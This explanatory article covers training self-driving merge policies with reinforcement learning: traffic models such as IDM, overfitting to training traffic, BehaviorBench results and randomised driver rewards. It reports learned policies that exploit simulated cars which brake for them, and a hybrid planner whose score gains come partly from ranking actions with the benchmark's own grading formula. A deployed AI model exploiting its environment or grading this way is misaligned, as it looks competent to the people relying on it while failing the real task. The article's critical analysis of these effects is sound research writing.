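# Training self-driving policies to handle unfamiliar behaviour by other road users

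## The driving task and how it is simulated

A self-driving car needs a driving policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to what it does next. Nowadays this rule is usually a neural network. One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Trial and error on public roads would be slow and dangerous, so most of the training happens in a simulator, where a second program moves all the other cars. If that program simulates only one kind of driver, the policy may handle that kind well and others badly, a failure that researchers call overfitting.

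Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Driving Policy Learning with Guided Meta Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training a range of simulated drivers, from obliging to obstructive, and then training the self-driving car among them. They tested this on a single manoeuvre, merging at a T-intersection without signals. This is a tiny part of driving, but it is small enough to describe in full, and its outcome depends on whether other drivers give way.

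The vehicle being trained or tested is the *ego vehicle*. Every other vehicle in the scene is a *social vehicle*, and the *traffic model* is the policy or formula that moves the social vehicles.

### Learning to merge by trial and error

The ego waits at the foot of the T-junction and has to cross the near lane of a two-way street to join the far one. Ten times a second, the simulator supplies an *observation*, here the positions and speeds of the vehicles in the scene. The policy uses the observation to choose an *action*, here a target speed. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by a tenth of a second and returns a *reward*, a number that is large and positive if the ego has just completed the turn, large and negative if it has just crashed, and small otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first observation until the ego completes the turn, crashes or reaches the time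 limit.

Waiting for a better gap earns nothing at the moment of waiting, so a policy that chased only the next reward would drive badly. Training instead maximises the expected *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards in the episode with later ones marked down:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward of 2.5 for finishing the turn counts for 1.51 if it arrives after 5 seconds (50 steps) and for only 0.55 if it arrives after 15. Discounting therefore gives the policy an incentive to finish quickly, which the penalty for crashing counteracts.

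The usual training algorithm in this work is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO first runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that situation. It then makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, before collecting a new batch. Repeated passes over the same data can change the policy too much, so PPO clips the training objective to remove any benefit from raising or lowering an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. For example, if the ego chose "3 m/s" with probability 0.30 and that action had a positive advantage, raising its probability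 above 0.36 brings no further benefit until the next batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

### The merge as a game

Earlier work on this intersection treated the social vehicles as part of the environment. Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) built the first version of the simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, and Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) adapted it in *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*. Both papers describe the merge as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker acts in an environment it cannot fully observe. This is usual when only one car is learning.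 In their survey of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note that single-agent methods assume the behaviour of other road users is fixed, predefined or modelled separately.

Lee and colleagues use a wider framework, the partially observable stochastic game. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines such a game by a set of agents, a set of states with a distribution over starting states, and each agent's actions, observations and reward function. The game also has transition probabilities, which link the joint action of all agents to the next state and to what each agent observes there. All agents act simultaneously, and a game with only one agent is a POMDP. The wider framework is useful because it gives social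 vehicles their own rewards, so a researcher who wants a different driver can change the reward instead of writing new rules by hand.

In the game of Lee and colleagues, agent 0 is the ego and agents 1 to n are the social vehicles driving along the main street. Each vehicle's physical state $x^i$ consists of two numbers for position and two for speed. Each social vehicle also has a hidden preference β, the weight it puts on the ego's reward. The full state of the game therefore has four numbers for the ego and five for each social vehicle.

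The ego observes every $x^i$ but none of the β values, so it has to infer what sort of driver each one is from their past movements, as a human would. The social vehicles can observe the whole state, including one another's preferences. Lee and colleagues make this assumption to keep the environment simple, but it gives the simulated drivers better information than any real driver has.

Every vehicle picks one of three target speeds: 0 m/s (stop), 0.5 m/s (creep) or 3 m/s (go). A low-level controller handles acceleration and braking. Vehicles follow fixed waypoints, so no policy has to learn steering. At full speed, which is only about 11 km/h, a vehicle moves 30 cm in each 0.1 s step.

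The base reward has three parts:

$$r^i = \begin{cases} r_{\text{goal}} & \text{if vehicle } i \text{ has reached its goal,} \\ r_{\text{fail}} & \text{if it has collided or left the road,} \\ r_{\text{speed}} \times \lVert v^i \rVert & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The ego's final reward is exactly this. The two earlier simulators put numbers to nearly the same scheme, for the ego alone:

| | Ma and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
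|---|---|---|
| Turn completed | +2 | +2.5 |
| Collision | −2 | −2 |
| Speed bonus per step | 0.01 × speed ÷ 3 m/s | 0.05 × speed |
| Time penalty per step | none | −0.0013 |

The speed bonus in the right-hand column is larger than it looks. If a step lasts 0.1 s, as it does in the simulator that Liu and colleagues adapted, the bonus adds up to 0.5 for every metre driven, so five metres of driving add as much reward as completing the turn. Because the total per metre is the same at any speed, the bonus rewards progress on a fixed path with no reversing, and the pressure to hurry comes from the discount and the small time penalty.

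### The Intelligent Driver Model

Simulators now control social vehicles in three main ways, and *Driving is a Game* (2025), a paper on motion planning, uses all three in its tests. In the first, the vehicles replay recorded trajectories and do not react to the ego. In the second, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead. In the third, they are controlled by a neural network trained on human driving data. IDM is more than twenty years old but still common. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *nuPlan-R* that two widely used planning benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, rely on it for their reactive traffic.

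Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, presented the model in 2000 as a way to reproduce the traffic jams they had measured on German freeways. The slightly simpler form below is the one that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, restate before proposing an extension:

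$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the rate at which the car is closing in. The first two terms of $\dot v$, the acceleration, describe driving on an empty road. A stationary car accelerates at its maximum $a$, and the acceleration falls to zero as $v$ approaches the desired speed $v_0$; the exponent δ, usually 4, sets how late this drop begins. The third term slows the car, depending on how the actual gap compares with a desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap consists of a standstill distance $s_0$, a distance $vT$ that keeps the car $T$ seconds behind the one ahead, and an extra distance that grows when the car is closing in. The parameter $b$ is the deceleration the driver finds comfortable.

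Kesting and colleagues give typical values for a car: $v_0$ = 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), δ = 4, $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1.4 m/s² and $b$ = 2 m/s². Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another that does 15 m/s, so that $\Delta v$ = 5 m/s. The desired gap is

$$s^* = 2 + 20 \times 1.5 + \frac{20 \times 5}{2\sqrt{1.4 \times 2}} = 2 + 30 + 29.9 = 61.9 \text{ m},$$

about one and a half times the gap the car actually has. The acceleration follows:

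$$\dot v = 1.4\left[1 - 0.6^4 - \left(\frac{61.9}{40}\right)^2\right] = 1.4\,[1 - 0.13 - 2.39] \approx -2.1 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The car brakes slightly harder than is comfortable. If the leader had also been driving at 20 m/s, the desired gap would have been 32 m, and the same formula would have given a gentle acceleration of 0.3 m/s².

The squared braking term also keeps IDM cars from running into the car ahead. A car approaching a standing obstacle must decelerate at $v^2/2s$ or more to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that at high approach speeds the model brakes at roughly that value squared, divided by $b$. If $b$ is 2 m/s², a car that needs to brake at 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.5 and brakes harder later, while a car that needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8, which lowers the deceleration it needs from then on.

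The only other vehicle in the IDM formula is the car ahead in the same lane. The formula has no term for a vehicle waiting at a side road, so an IDM car drives past it as if it were not there. When a vehicle cuts in and becomes the new leader, the gap $s$ shrinks suddenly, and the IDM car can brake violently. Kesting and colleagues simulated a car at 80 km/h with another cutting in 10 m ahead at the same speed. The IDM car braked at 8 m/s², the maximum they treated as physically possible, even though there was no imminent danger of a crash. They extended the model to soften this reaction.

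The effect also appears in benchmarks. Peng and colleagues ran the same planner for eight seconds at a time in several kinds of traffic. IDM cars never left the road, and they hit each other less often (0.17%) than cars in any other kind of traffic. But their rate of collisions with the ego was 2.33%, against 1.45% for the learned drivers proposed as a replacement. Peng and colleagues attribute the higher rate to IDM tracking only the vehicle in front, which delays its reaction to anything else. IDM traffic was also the most uniform they measured.

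### Conservative and aggressive drivers

A merge needs drivers who sometimes give way, so the T-intersection simulator adds a yielding rule to IDM. Liu and colleagues use two types of driver. Conservative drivers have a desired speed of 2.4 m/s, keep 0.5 to 0.7 m from the car in front, and yield if the ego moves in front of them. Aggressive drivers have a desired speed of 3 m/s, keep a gap of 0.3 to 0.5 m, and drive into the ego instead of yielding. No driver on the main street turns or changes lanes, and each stays the same type for the whole episode. Traffic drives on the left, so the ego turns right, whereas in Lee and colleagues' work it turns left.

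These gaps are much smaller than real ones. At 3 m/s, a car covers half a metre in a sixth of a second, whereas the standard IDM car keeps a gap of a second and a half. The spacing is tight so that the ego has no comfortable gap to turn through. To complete the turn, it has to identify a driver who will yield and cut in front of that car. If it chooses wrongly, it usually crashes, although a safety checker limits its acceleration when it comes dangerously close to another car.

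The difficulty of guessing a driver's type depends on the simulator's settings. In the simulator of Ma and colleagues, both types have the same desired speed of 3 m/s, and their spacing overlaps. When a conservative driver notices the ego, it closes its gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 of the original, while an aggressive driver closes it to between 0.4 and 0.7. Liu and colleagues' two types differ in speed, and their gap ranges meet only at 0.5 m, so a few seconds of observation should be enough to identify most drivers' types. On their project page, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) list three settings, in which each driver is conservative with probability 0.25, 0.4 or 0.6. With fewer conservative drivers, the ego may have to wait longer for one.

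### Success, collision and timeout

A test episode ends in *success* if the ego completes the turn, in *collision* if it hits another vehicle, and in *timeout* if it has done neither within the time limit, which is 200 steps (20 seconds) in Ma and colleagues' simulator. Liu and colleagues test each policy on 500 randomly generated cases that were not used in training and report the percentage of each outcome.

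Any one of these figures is easy to improve at the expense of the others. A car can avoid collisions by never leaving the side road, or avoid timing out by pulling out immediately regardless of traffic. A success rate also doesn't distinguish between types of failure, so a rate of 80% could describe a policy that crashes in every fifth episode or one that stays at the junction in every fifth episode. The Success Rate in *nuPlan-R* has this weakness because it counts both severe collisions and extremely low progress as failures.

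The balance between crashes and timeouts depends partly on the rewards the researchers choose. Ma and colleagues give +2 for completing the turn and −2 for a collision, plus a tiny speed bonus that can be ignored here. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ therefore earns $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$ on average, while a timeout earns nothing. When time is about to run out, a policy that maximises reward should take any gap that offers a better than even chance of avoiding a collision, a risk that no sensible driver would take. A heavier collision penalty would make the ego more patient, which would reduce crashes and increase timeouts without improving its judgement of other drivers.

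Whether a timeout is a failure also depends on the traffic. When most of the approaching drivers are aggressive and half a metre apart, there may be no safe way into the far lane within 20 seconds, and staying put is then correct.

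## Why a policy overfits the traffic it was trained with

A driving policy learns from the consequences of its actions, and in a simulator those consequences depend partly on the traffic model. If the other vehicles always react in the same way, the policy can learn to depend on that reaction, and nothing in training will reveal this dependence.

### Other drivers as part of the environment

When the ego acts, the outcome depends on the laws of motion and on what the social vehicles do at the same moment. Let $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that state $s$ leads to state $s'$ when the ego takes action $a$ and the social vehicles take the joint action $b$. Let $\pi_S(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the traffic model chooses $b$. The ego only ever experiences the two combined:

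$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_S(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

As long as $\pi_S$ stays fixed, so does $P$, and the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. In the simulator of Liu and colleagues, a moving car needs a certain distance to stop, and a car with a desired speed of 2.4 m/s gives way to the ego. Both hold in every training episode, so the learner cannot tell from any amount of that simulator's data that only the first holds elsewhere.

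Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same situation for games in general. Once the other players' policies are fixed, finding the best policy means solving a form of Markov decision process, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt. The solution is a *best response*, the policy that gets the most reward against those particular players, but it may do badly against others. To measure this effect, Lanctot and colleagues trained players several times with the same algorithm but different random seeds, then paired players from different runs. In a small game of laser tag, players got 34.2% less reward on average with a player from another run than with the one they had trained with.

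A policy can also overfit when it is trained by *self-play*, in which copies of it control all or most of the vehicles. The traffic changes as the policy improves, but at any given moment all the copies have the same habits. For example, if the copies settle on a convention that the car nearer the junction goes first, the policy gets no practice with a driver who ignores it.

### "Slow means safe to go"

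A hypothetical example at the T-intersection shows how large the effect could be. Liu and colleagues' slow, conservative drivers always yield, and their fast, aggressive ones never do. In training, the ego therefore gets through every time it pulls out in front of a slow car. PPO assigns that action a positive advantage and keeps raising its probability, until the policy in effect treats any slow car as safe to pull out in front of.

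In this traffic the rule is correct and easy to apply. Liu and colleagues recorded trajectories with no ego vehicle in the scene, compressed them with a neural network, and found that a simple classifier could then distinguish the two types of driver with 98% accuracy. The ego vehicle can therefore identify a yielding driver from ordinary car-following, before the two interact.

Now suppose that 30% of the slow drivers in a new simulator do not yield, perhaps because they are distracted or looking for an address. Each time the ego pulls out in front of a slow car, it has a 30% chance of a collision, whereas in training it had none. If it does this once per episode, it crashes in about 150 of 500 test episodes. If it needs a slow car to yield in each of the two lanes, it gets through with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and crashes in 51% of episodes, or about 255. A simulation would probably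 produce somewhat fewer crashes, because the safety checker would prevent some collisions and some gaps would be wide enough without anyone yielding.

The ego could protect itself by creeping forward first and watching whether the approaching car brakes. Say that this takes two seconds and always gives the right answer. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of 20 steps shrinks a reward by 18%. If only the rewards for completing the turn (2.5) and for a collision (−2) count, and the turn itself takes no time, the two options earn on average:

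| | Go at once | Creep first |
|---|---|---|
| Training traffic: every slow driver yields | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| New traffic: 30% of slow drivers do not yield | 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.15 | at least 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.43 |

In the new traffic, creeping is the better choice because the ego can stay where it is if the other car keeps coming. In the training traffic, creeping wastes time, so PPO will train it away even if the ego began training with the habit of checking before it pulled out.

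Overfitting can also make the ego too timid. No fast driver yields in training, so the ego learns to let them all pass, and among fast drivers who would have made room it waits until time runs out. Removing the difference in speed between drivers who yield and those who don't would not help much. In the simulator of Ma and colleagues, speed doesn't indicate who will yield, so the ego has to judge drivers by the gap they keep to the car in front. The researchers chose that link between gap and yielding too, and drivers elsewhere may not follow it.

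### BehaviorBench

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests policies trained on a very large scale for this kind of overfitting. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, tests each planner (the program that drives the ego) in eight kinds of traffic. The benchmark runs on PufferDrive, a simulator fast enough to train a policy on 100 billion agent steps (each one decision by one car) in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

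The test scenarios start from real situations in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which was recorded in six US cities. One set is a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, and the other is the 1,000 that score highest on a formula for interactivity. The formula gives the most weight to the number of vehicles whose paths cross the ego's (30%) and the time the ego spends within three seconds of a collision (20%). It halves the score if the ego can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes.

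The eight kinds of traffic are:

- **IDM**;
- **self-play**, in which a policy trained by PPO among copies of itself drives the cars;
- **SMART**, a neural network that imitates the human drivers in the Waymo recordings;
- **replay** of the recorded trajectories;
- **aggressive**, **normal** and **cautious** drivers, all from a single network that takes its own reward weights as an input;
- a **mixture** of these three styles.

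The aggressive drivers have a speed limit of 45 m/s, a collision penalty of 0.3 and a further penalty for coming within one second of hitting the car ahead. Normal drivers have a limit of 20 m/s and a collision penalty of 3, and the further penalty applies within three seconds. Cautious drivers have a limit of 10 m/s and a collision penalty of 3, and the further penalty applies within eight seconds. When Distelzweig and colleagues used each style to drive the ego vehicle through IDM traffic, the aggressive style crashed most often, and the other two crashed equally rarely.

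An episode ends when the ego reaches its goal, hits something or leaves the road. Each one receives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - C)(1 - O)\,G\,\left(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\right)$$

$C$ is 1 if the ego caused a collision, $O$ is 1 if it left the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reached the goal; otherwise they are 0. A single failure therefore makes the score zero. The terms in the last bracket measure the quality of the drive: comfort (how rarely the ego accelerated or jerked too hard), alignment (how much of the time it pointed within 15 degrees of the lane's direction) and centring (how close it stayed to the centre of the lane). A successful drive with 0.5 for comfort, 0.9 for alignment and 0.8 for centring scores 0.79.

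IDM, SMART and the self-play policy also serve as planners. A fourth planner, PDM, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge without any learning. It assumes that the other cars will hold their speed and direction for four seconds, simulates 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds, and picks the best. It cannot change lanes. The last planner, PDM+PPO, is a hybrid that uses PDM for as long as PDM finds an acceptable option and otherwise turns to the self-play policy. The average scores on the interactive scenarios, multiplied by 100, are:

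| Traffic | IDM planner | PDM | SMART | Self-play | PDM+PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.11 | 24.11 | 28.13 | 45.08 | 57.10 |
| Self-play | 20.61 | 29.23 | 33.84 | 59.45 | 73.98 |
| SMART | 15.74 | 30.44 | 36.76 | 47.23 | 62.90 |
| Replay | 12.17 | 20.68 | 38.29 | 37.07 | 52.37 |
| Aggressive | 11.22 | 20.76 | 23.68 | 46.47 | 53.21 |
| Normal | 7.95 | 14.02 | 18.77 | 42.57 | 46.98 |
| Cautious | 5.36 | 8.42 | 9.96 | 40.14 | 39.10 |
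| Mixture | 7.76 | 12.69 | 14.92 | 42.57 | 44.88 |

Excluding the hybrid, the self-play policy scores highest in every kind of traffic except replay. On the random scenarios its advantage mostly disappears, and PDM beats it in four of the eight. Cautious traffic is the hardest for four of the five planners, because slow drivers who keep giving way block the road. SMART caused a collision in 35.7% of its interactive scenarios with cautious traffic.

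Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. Their main evidence is the policy's at-fault collision rate on the interactive scenarios, measured at intervals throughout training. The rate stayed close to zero against self-play traffic but was about ten times higher against IDM traffic, where it showed no steady improvement over 100 billion agent steps. The gap was even larger for a second policy, whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

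### How much of the drop is overfitting?

The benchmark scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. The self-play planner's score falls by 24%, from 59.45 in its own traffic to 45.08 in IDM traffic. But the IDM planner, which isn't trained and so can't overfit, falls by 27%, from 20.61 in self-play traffic to 15.11 in traffic of its own kind. PDM and SMART fall by 18% and 17%. Self-play traffic is easier than IDM traffic for all four. One likely reason is that self-play drivers have learned to avoid collisions with whatever is around them, while an IDM car reacts only to the vehicle ahead in its lane. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so nothing else makes an IDM car slow down or stop at a junction.

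At-fault collisions also account for only a small part of the lost score. In the one training run that Distelzweig and colleagues break down fully, the self-play planner reached its goal in 96.9% of interactive scenarios in its own traffic and in 80.2% in IDM traffic, a drop of 16.7 percentage points. At-fault collisions rose by 3.5 points and departures from the road by 0.2. The other 13 points must come from episodes in which the ego vehicle got stuck or another car ran into it.

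The collision curves are better evidence, since they measure the failure directly and rule out the explanation that the policy needed more training. They still need a control, because harder traffic would also raise the collision rate of a policy that had not overfitted. The same breakdown gives the at-fault collision rates of all five planners:

| Planner | Interactive: self-play traffic | Interactive: IDM traffic | Random: self-play traffic | Random: IDM traffic |
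|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| PDM | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 14.3% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| PDM+PPO | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

On the interactive scenarios, the self-play planner's rate rises eightfold, while one rule-based planner's rate hardly changes and the other's doubles. This is the pattern overfitting would produce. However, SMART's rate also quadruples, even though it learned from recordings of human drivers and never trained against self-play traffic. On the random scenarios, PDM's rate rises sixfold, slightly more than the self-play planner's, although the numbers are small (2 scenarios against 12). The rule-based planners are also a poor comparison because they attempt so little, which gives them fewer chances to crash in contested spaces. In interactive IDM traffic, the IDM planner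 reaches its goal in 15.4% of scenarios and PDM in 24.8%.

A proper control would keep the learning algorithm the same and change only the training traffic. BehaviorBench has no such comparison for its self-play policy, but Gulino, Fu and colleagues made one for IDM traffic in *Waymax* (2023), the paper that introduced the simulator of that name. They trained a policy with DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, once among IDM cars and once among replayed cars, and then tested both policies in both kinds of traffic. The percentages below are the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over three training runs:

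| | Tested in IDM traffic | Tested in replay traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in IDM traffic | 6.50% | 25.15% |
| Trained in replay traffic | 4.91% | 8.67% |

Replay traffic is harder for both policies. The bottom row shows that even the policy trained in it collides 1.8 times as often there as in IDM traffic. If difficulty alone explained the IDM-trained policy's results, its collision rate should have risen by about the same factor, to 11.5%, but it rose to more than twice that. Gulino and colleagues suggest that the policy exploits the IDM cars, which stop for the ego vehicle, so it has little need to learn to avoid collisions itself. The left-hand column fits this explanation, because the policy trained in replay traffic, where cars never brake for it, was safer even in IDM traffic.

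Policies therefore do overfit to the traffic they train with, and in *Waymax* the effect was large. Its size is less certain for self-play, because the eightfold rise in BehaviorBench probably comes from both overfitting and harder traffic, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), however, describes self-play policies that kept their gains in unfamiliar traffic. These policies first imitated drivers in Boston and then practised in self-play on the streets of Singapore. Their improvement persisted when the other cars replayed recorded trajectories or were driven by policies from independent training runs. The training scenes had not been chosen to resemble the test scenes, and a classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. These policies started by imitating human drivers, whereas the BehaviorBench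 policy learned from scratch, which may explain much of the difference between their results.

### What a test in IDM traffic can miss

Gulino and colleagues' IDM-trained policy had a collision rate of 6.50% in IDM traffic and 25.15% in other traffic. They would have missed the higher rate if they had tested only in IDM traffic, and many studies test only in the traffic used for training. Ma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each trained and tested their policies in IDM traffic, and Lee and colleagues later observed that such policies cope badly with other drivers. Testing from new starting positions does not show how a policy handles unfamiliar drivers. Liu and colleagues used unseen test cases, but slow cars still yielded in every one.

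IDM traffic can also put planners in the wrong order, including ones that never trained in it. Peng and colleagues scored a range of planners on nuPlan's hardest scenarios, first with IDM cars and then with cars driven by a neural network that had learned from recorded traffic:

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |
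| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Recorded human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM builds its candidate plans with the IDM formula. In IDM traffic it beats both Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF, which learned by imitating human drivers, but in learned traffic it falls behind both. In the bottom row, the ego repeats exactly what the human driver did. It scores lower than PDM in IDM traffic but far higher than any of the three planners in learned traffic. Testing in IDM traffic ranks PDM above the human it is supposed to approximate, so the benchmark is at least partly measuring how well a planner fits in with IDM cars.

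*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) points out that replay traffic can distort results because replayed cars can drive into the ego from behind. BehaviorBench does not count most of these collisions as the ego's fault, but they end the episode before the ego reaches its goal, so the score is still zero. The at-fault collision rate is a fairer measure, and it is high for the self-play planner, at 21.2% on the interactive scenarios with replay traffic, compared with 4.0% in IDM traffic and 0.5% in self-play traffic. Real drivers brake when somebody cuts in, so they would have avoided some of these collisions, but the rate still shows how often the policy relies on other cars to react.

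### Checking the policy's choices with simple rules

The hybrid planner, PDM+PPO, leaves the self-play policy unchanged and restricts when and how the ego uses it. At each step, PDM scores its 15 candidate plans. If at least one avoids a collision, stays on the road and makes progress, the ego follows the best. If all fail, the planner simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most probable actions for one second, assuming the other cars hold their speed and direction, and picks the action with the highest BehaviorBench score.

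The resulting policy scores best in seven of the eight kinds of traffic on the interactive scenarios and in all eight on the random ones. It has a lower at-fault collision rate than the self-play policy in every kind of traffic on the interactive scenarios. The rate drops from 4.0% to 0.8% in IDM traffic and from 21.2% to 11.5% in replay traffic, which is still about one scenario in nine.

Some of the hybrid's gain in score comes from ranking its possible actions with the same formula that the benchmark uses to grade it. It reaches its goal less often than the self-play policy in six of the eight kinds of interactive traffic. In IDM traffic, for example, its success rate is 76.7%, compared with 80.2% for the self-play policy. Its score is higher mainly because it drives more smoothly and keeps to its lane better, with an average alignment of 85% instead of 69%.

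The hybrid beats PDM only slightly on benchmarks with other scoring rules. It scores 92.49 against PDM's 92.13 on Val14, a set of mostly routine nuPlan scenarios, and 43.24 against 41.68 on interPlan, a set of 80 harder ones. The self-play policy alone scores 67.24 on Val14 and 42.10 on interPlan. The nuPlan simulator was too slow for the one-second simulations, so on both benchmarks the hybrid took the policy's most likely action instead.

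The check depends on a crude model of other drivers. On the interactive scenarios, Distelzweig and colleagues found that simulating more than one second ahead made the hybrid perform worse. They attribute this to the check's assumption that other cars will not respond to the ego, which makes the planner too cautious in dense traffic. The hybrid also still scores 23% lower in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic, about the same drop as for the policy inside it. Filtering out bad actions makes the ego safer, but it cannot add skills the policy had no reason to learn, such as creeping forward to see whether a slow car will stop. To learn those, the policy needs training traffic in which drivers behave differently from one another.

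## Producing different drivers by randomising their rewards

Adding random noise to simulated drivers' actions, the simplest way to vary them, would hardly change the traffic at the T-intersection. Suppose a social vehicle chooses a target speed ten times a second and always chooses 3 m/s, but the simulator replaces one choice in five with a random pick from the three target speeds. If the car reached each target speed instantly, it would cover 5.3 m in two seconds on average instead of 6 m, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 m. To stand still for those two seconds and let the ego through, it would have to pick "stop" 20 times in a row, which has a probability of about 3 in 10²⁴. The random choices mostly average out, so all the cars would drive in nearly the same way, with slightly jerky motion.

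*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in simulated football. An idle player far from the ball can take random actions without affecting the attack. Diversity measures that compare two policies' actions would still rate the resulting teams as very different.

Differences that last a whole episode are more useful. The conservative and aggressive IDM drivers differ this way because each keeps its own desired speed and gap, but researchers had to specify by hand how each type responds when the ego pulls out. If they vary the driver's reward instead, the driver learns its behaviour in training. A driver rewarded when the ego completes its turn has a reason to slow down early, hold the gap open and speed up again afterwards. These actions fit together because they all serve the same reward.

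### The preference reward

Lee and colleagues give each social vehicle $i$ the reward

$$R^i = r^i + \beta^i r^0.$$

The first term, $r^i$, is the vehicle's own base reward for reaching the end of the road, avoiding collisions and continuing to move. The second is the ego's base reward, $r^0$, multiplied by the vehicle's preference β. With β = 0, the driver is selfish and brakes for the ego only to protect itself. A positive β encourages yielding, because the driver gains when the ego does well. If β is negative, the driver gains when the ego does badly, and can do so just by delaying the ego, because a delayed reward is worth less.

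Suppose that a social vehicle approaches the junction as the ego waits to pull out. If it passes, it earns 1.0 and the ego, which has to wait, earns 0.2. If it yields, it earns 0.7 and the ego 0.8. If they crash, each gets −1. These numbers are invented, but they show how β changes the best choice:

| β | Pass: 1.0 + 0.2β | Yield: 0.7 + 0.8β | Crash: −1 − β | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.4 | −1.7 | 2.0 | crash |
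| −1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | pass |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.0 | pass |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.5 | pass or yield |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −2.0 | yield |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | −4.0 | yield |

Yielding lowers the driver's own reward by 0.3 and raises the ego's by 0.6, so the driver does better by yielding when β exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. β is the most reward a driver will give up for each unit the ego gains. If yielding lowered the driver's reward by only 0.1, because the car was going to slow down anyway, every driver with a β above 0.17 would yield. Two drivers with β = 0.2 and β = 0.4 would both pass in the first situation and both yield in the second. They would behave differently only in situations where the threshold falls between 0.2 and 0.4.

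### When a crash becomes a gain

At the other end of the scale, the social vehicle gets more reward from crashing than from passing when −1 − β is greater than 1.0 + 0.2β, which happens once β falls below about −1.67. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but in general, if both vehicles receive a penalty of −1 for a crash, the social vehicle's total reward from crashing into the ego is −(1 + β), which is zero at β = −1 and positive below it. This follows from the formula, but Lee and colleagues do not report it as a finding.

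They trained their social vehicles with β between −1 and 3, and the collision penalty disappears at −1. Some of their tests go down to −3, and a driver trained for that value is rewarded for ramming the ego vehicle.

Even at β = −1, a driver may not brake, because the threshold of −1.67 applies only while the car can still pass. If the ego has already pulled out in front of it, the car can only yield or crash. At β = −1, yielding earns −0.1 and crashing earns 0, so the car keeps going. In this example, it yields only when β is above −0.94. The aggressive IDM drivers similarly drive into the ego instead of yielding.

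A negative β also rewards a driver when the ego crashes into somebody else. With β = −1, the driver gains 1 from such a crash and loses nothing, so it can increase its reward by trapping the ego in the path of another car. As β falls further, the driver's own reward matters less, and the driver becomes more like the purely adversarial drivers that some researchers train.

### Evidence from games

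Much of the evidence for randomising rewards comes from games. Rahmani and colleagues note that reinforcement learning research on mixed traffic has concentrated on controlling the ego vehicle and has done less to generate varied traffic.

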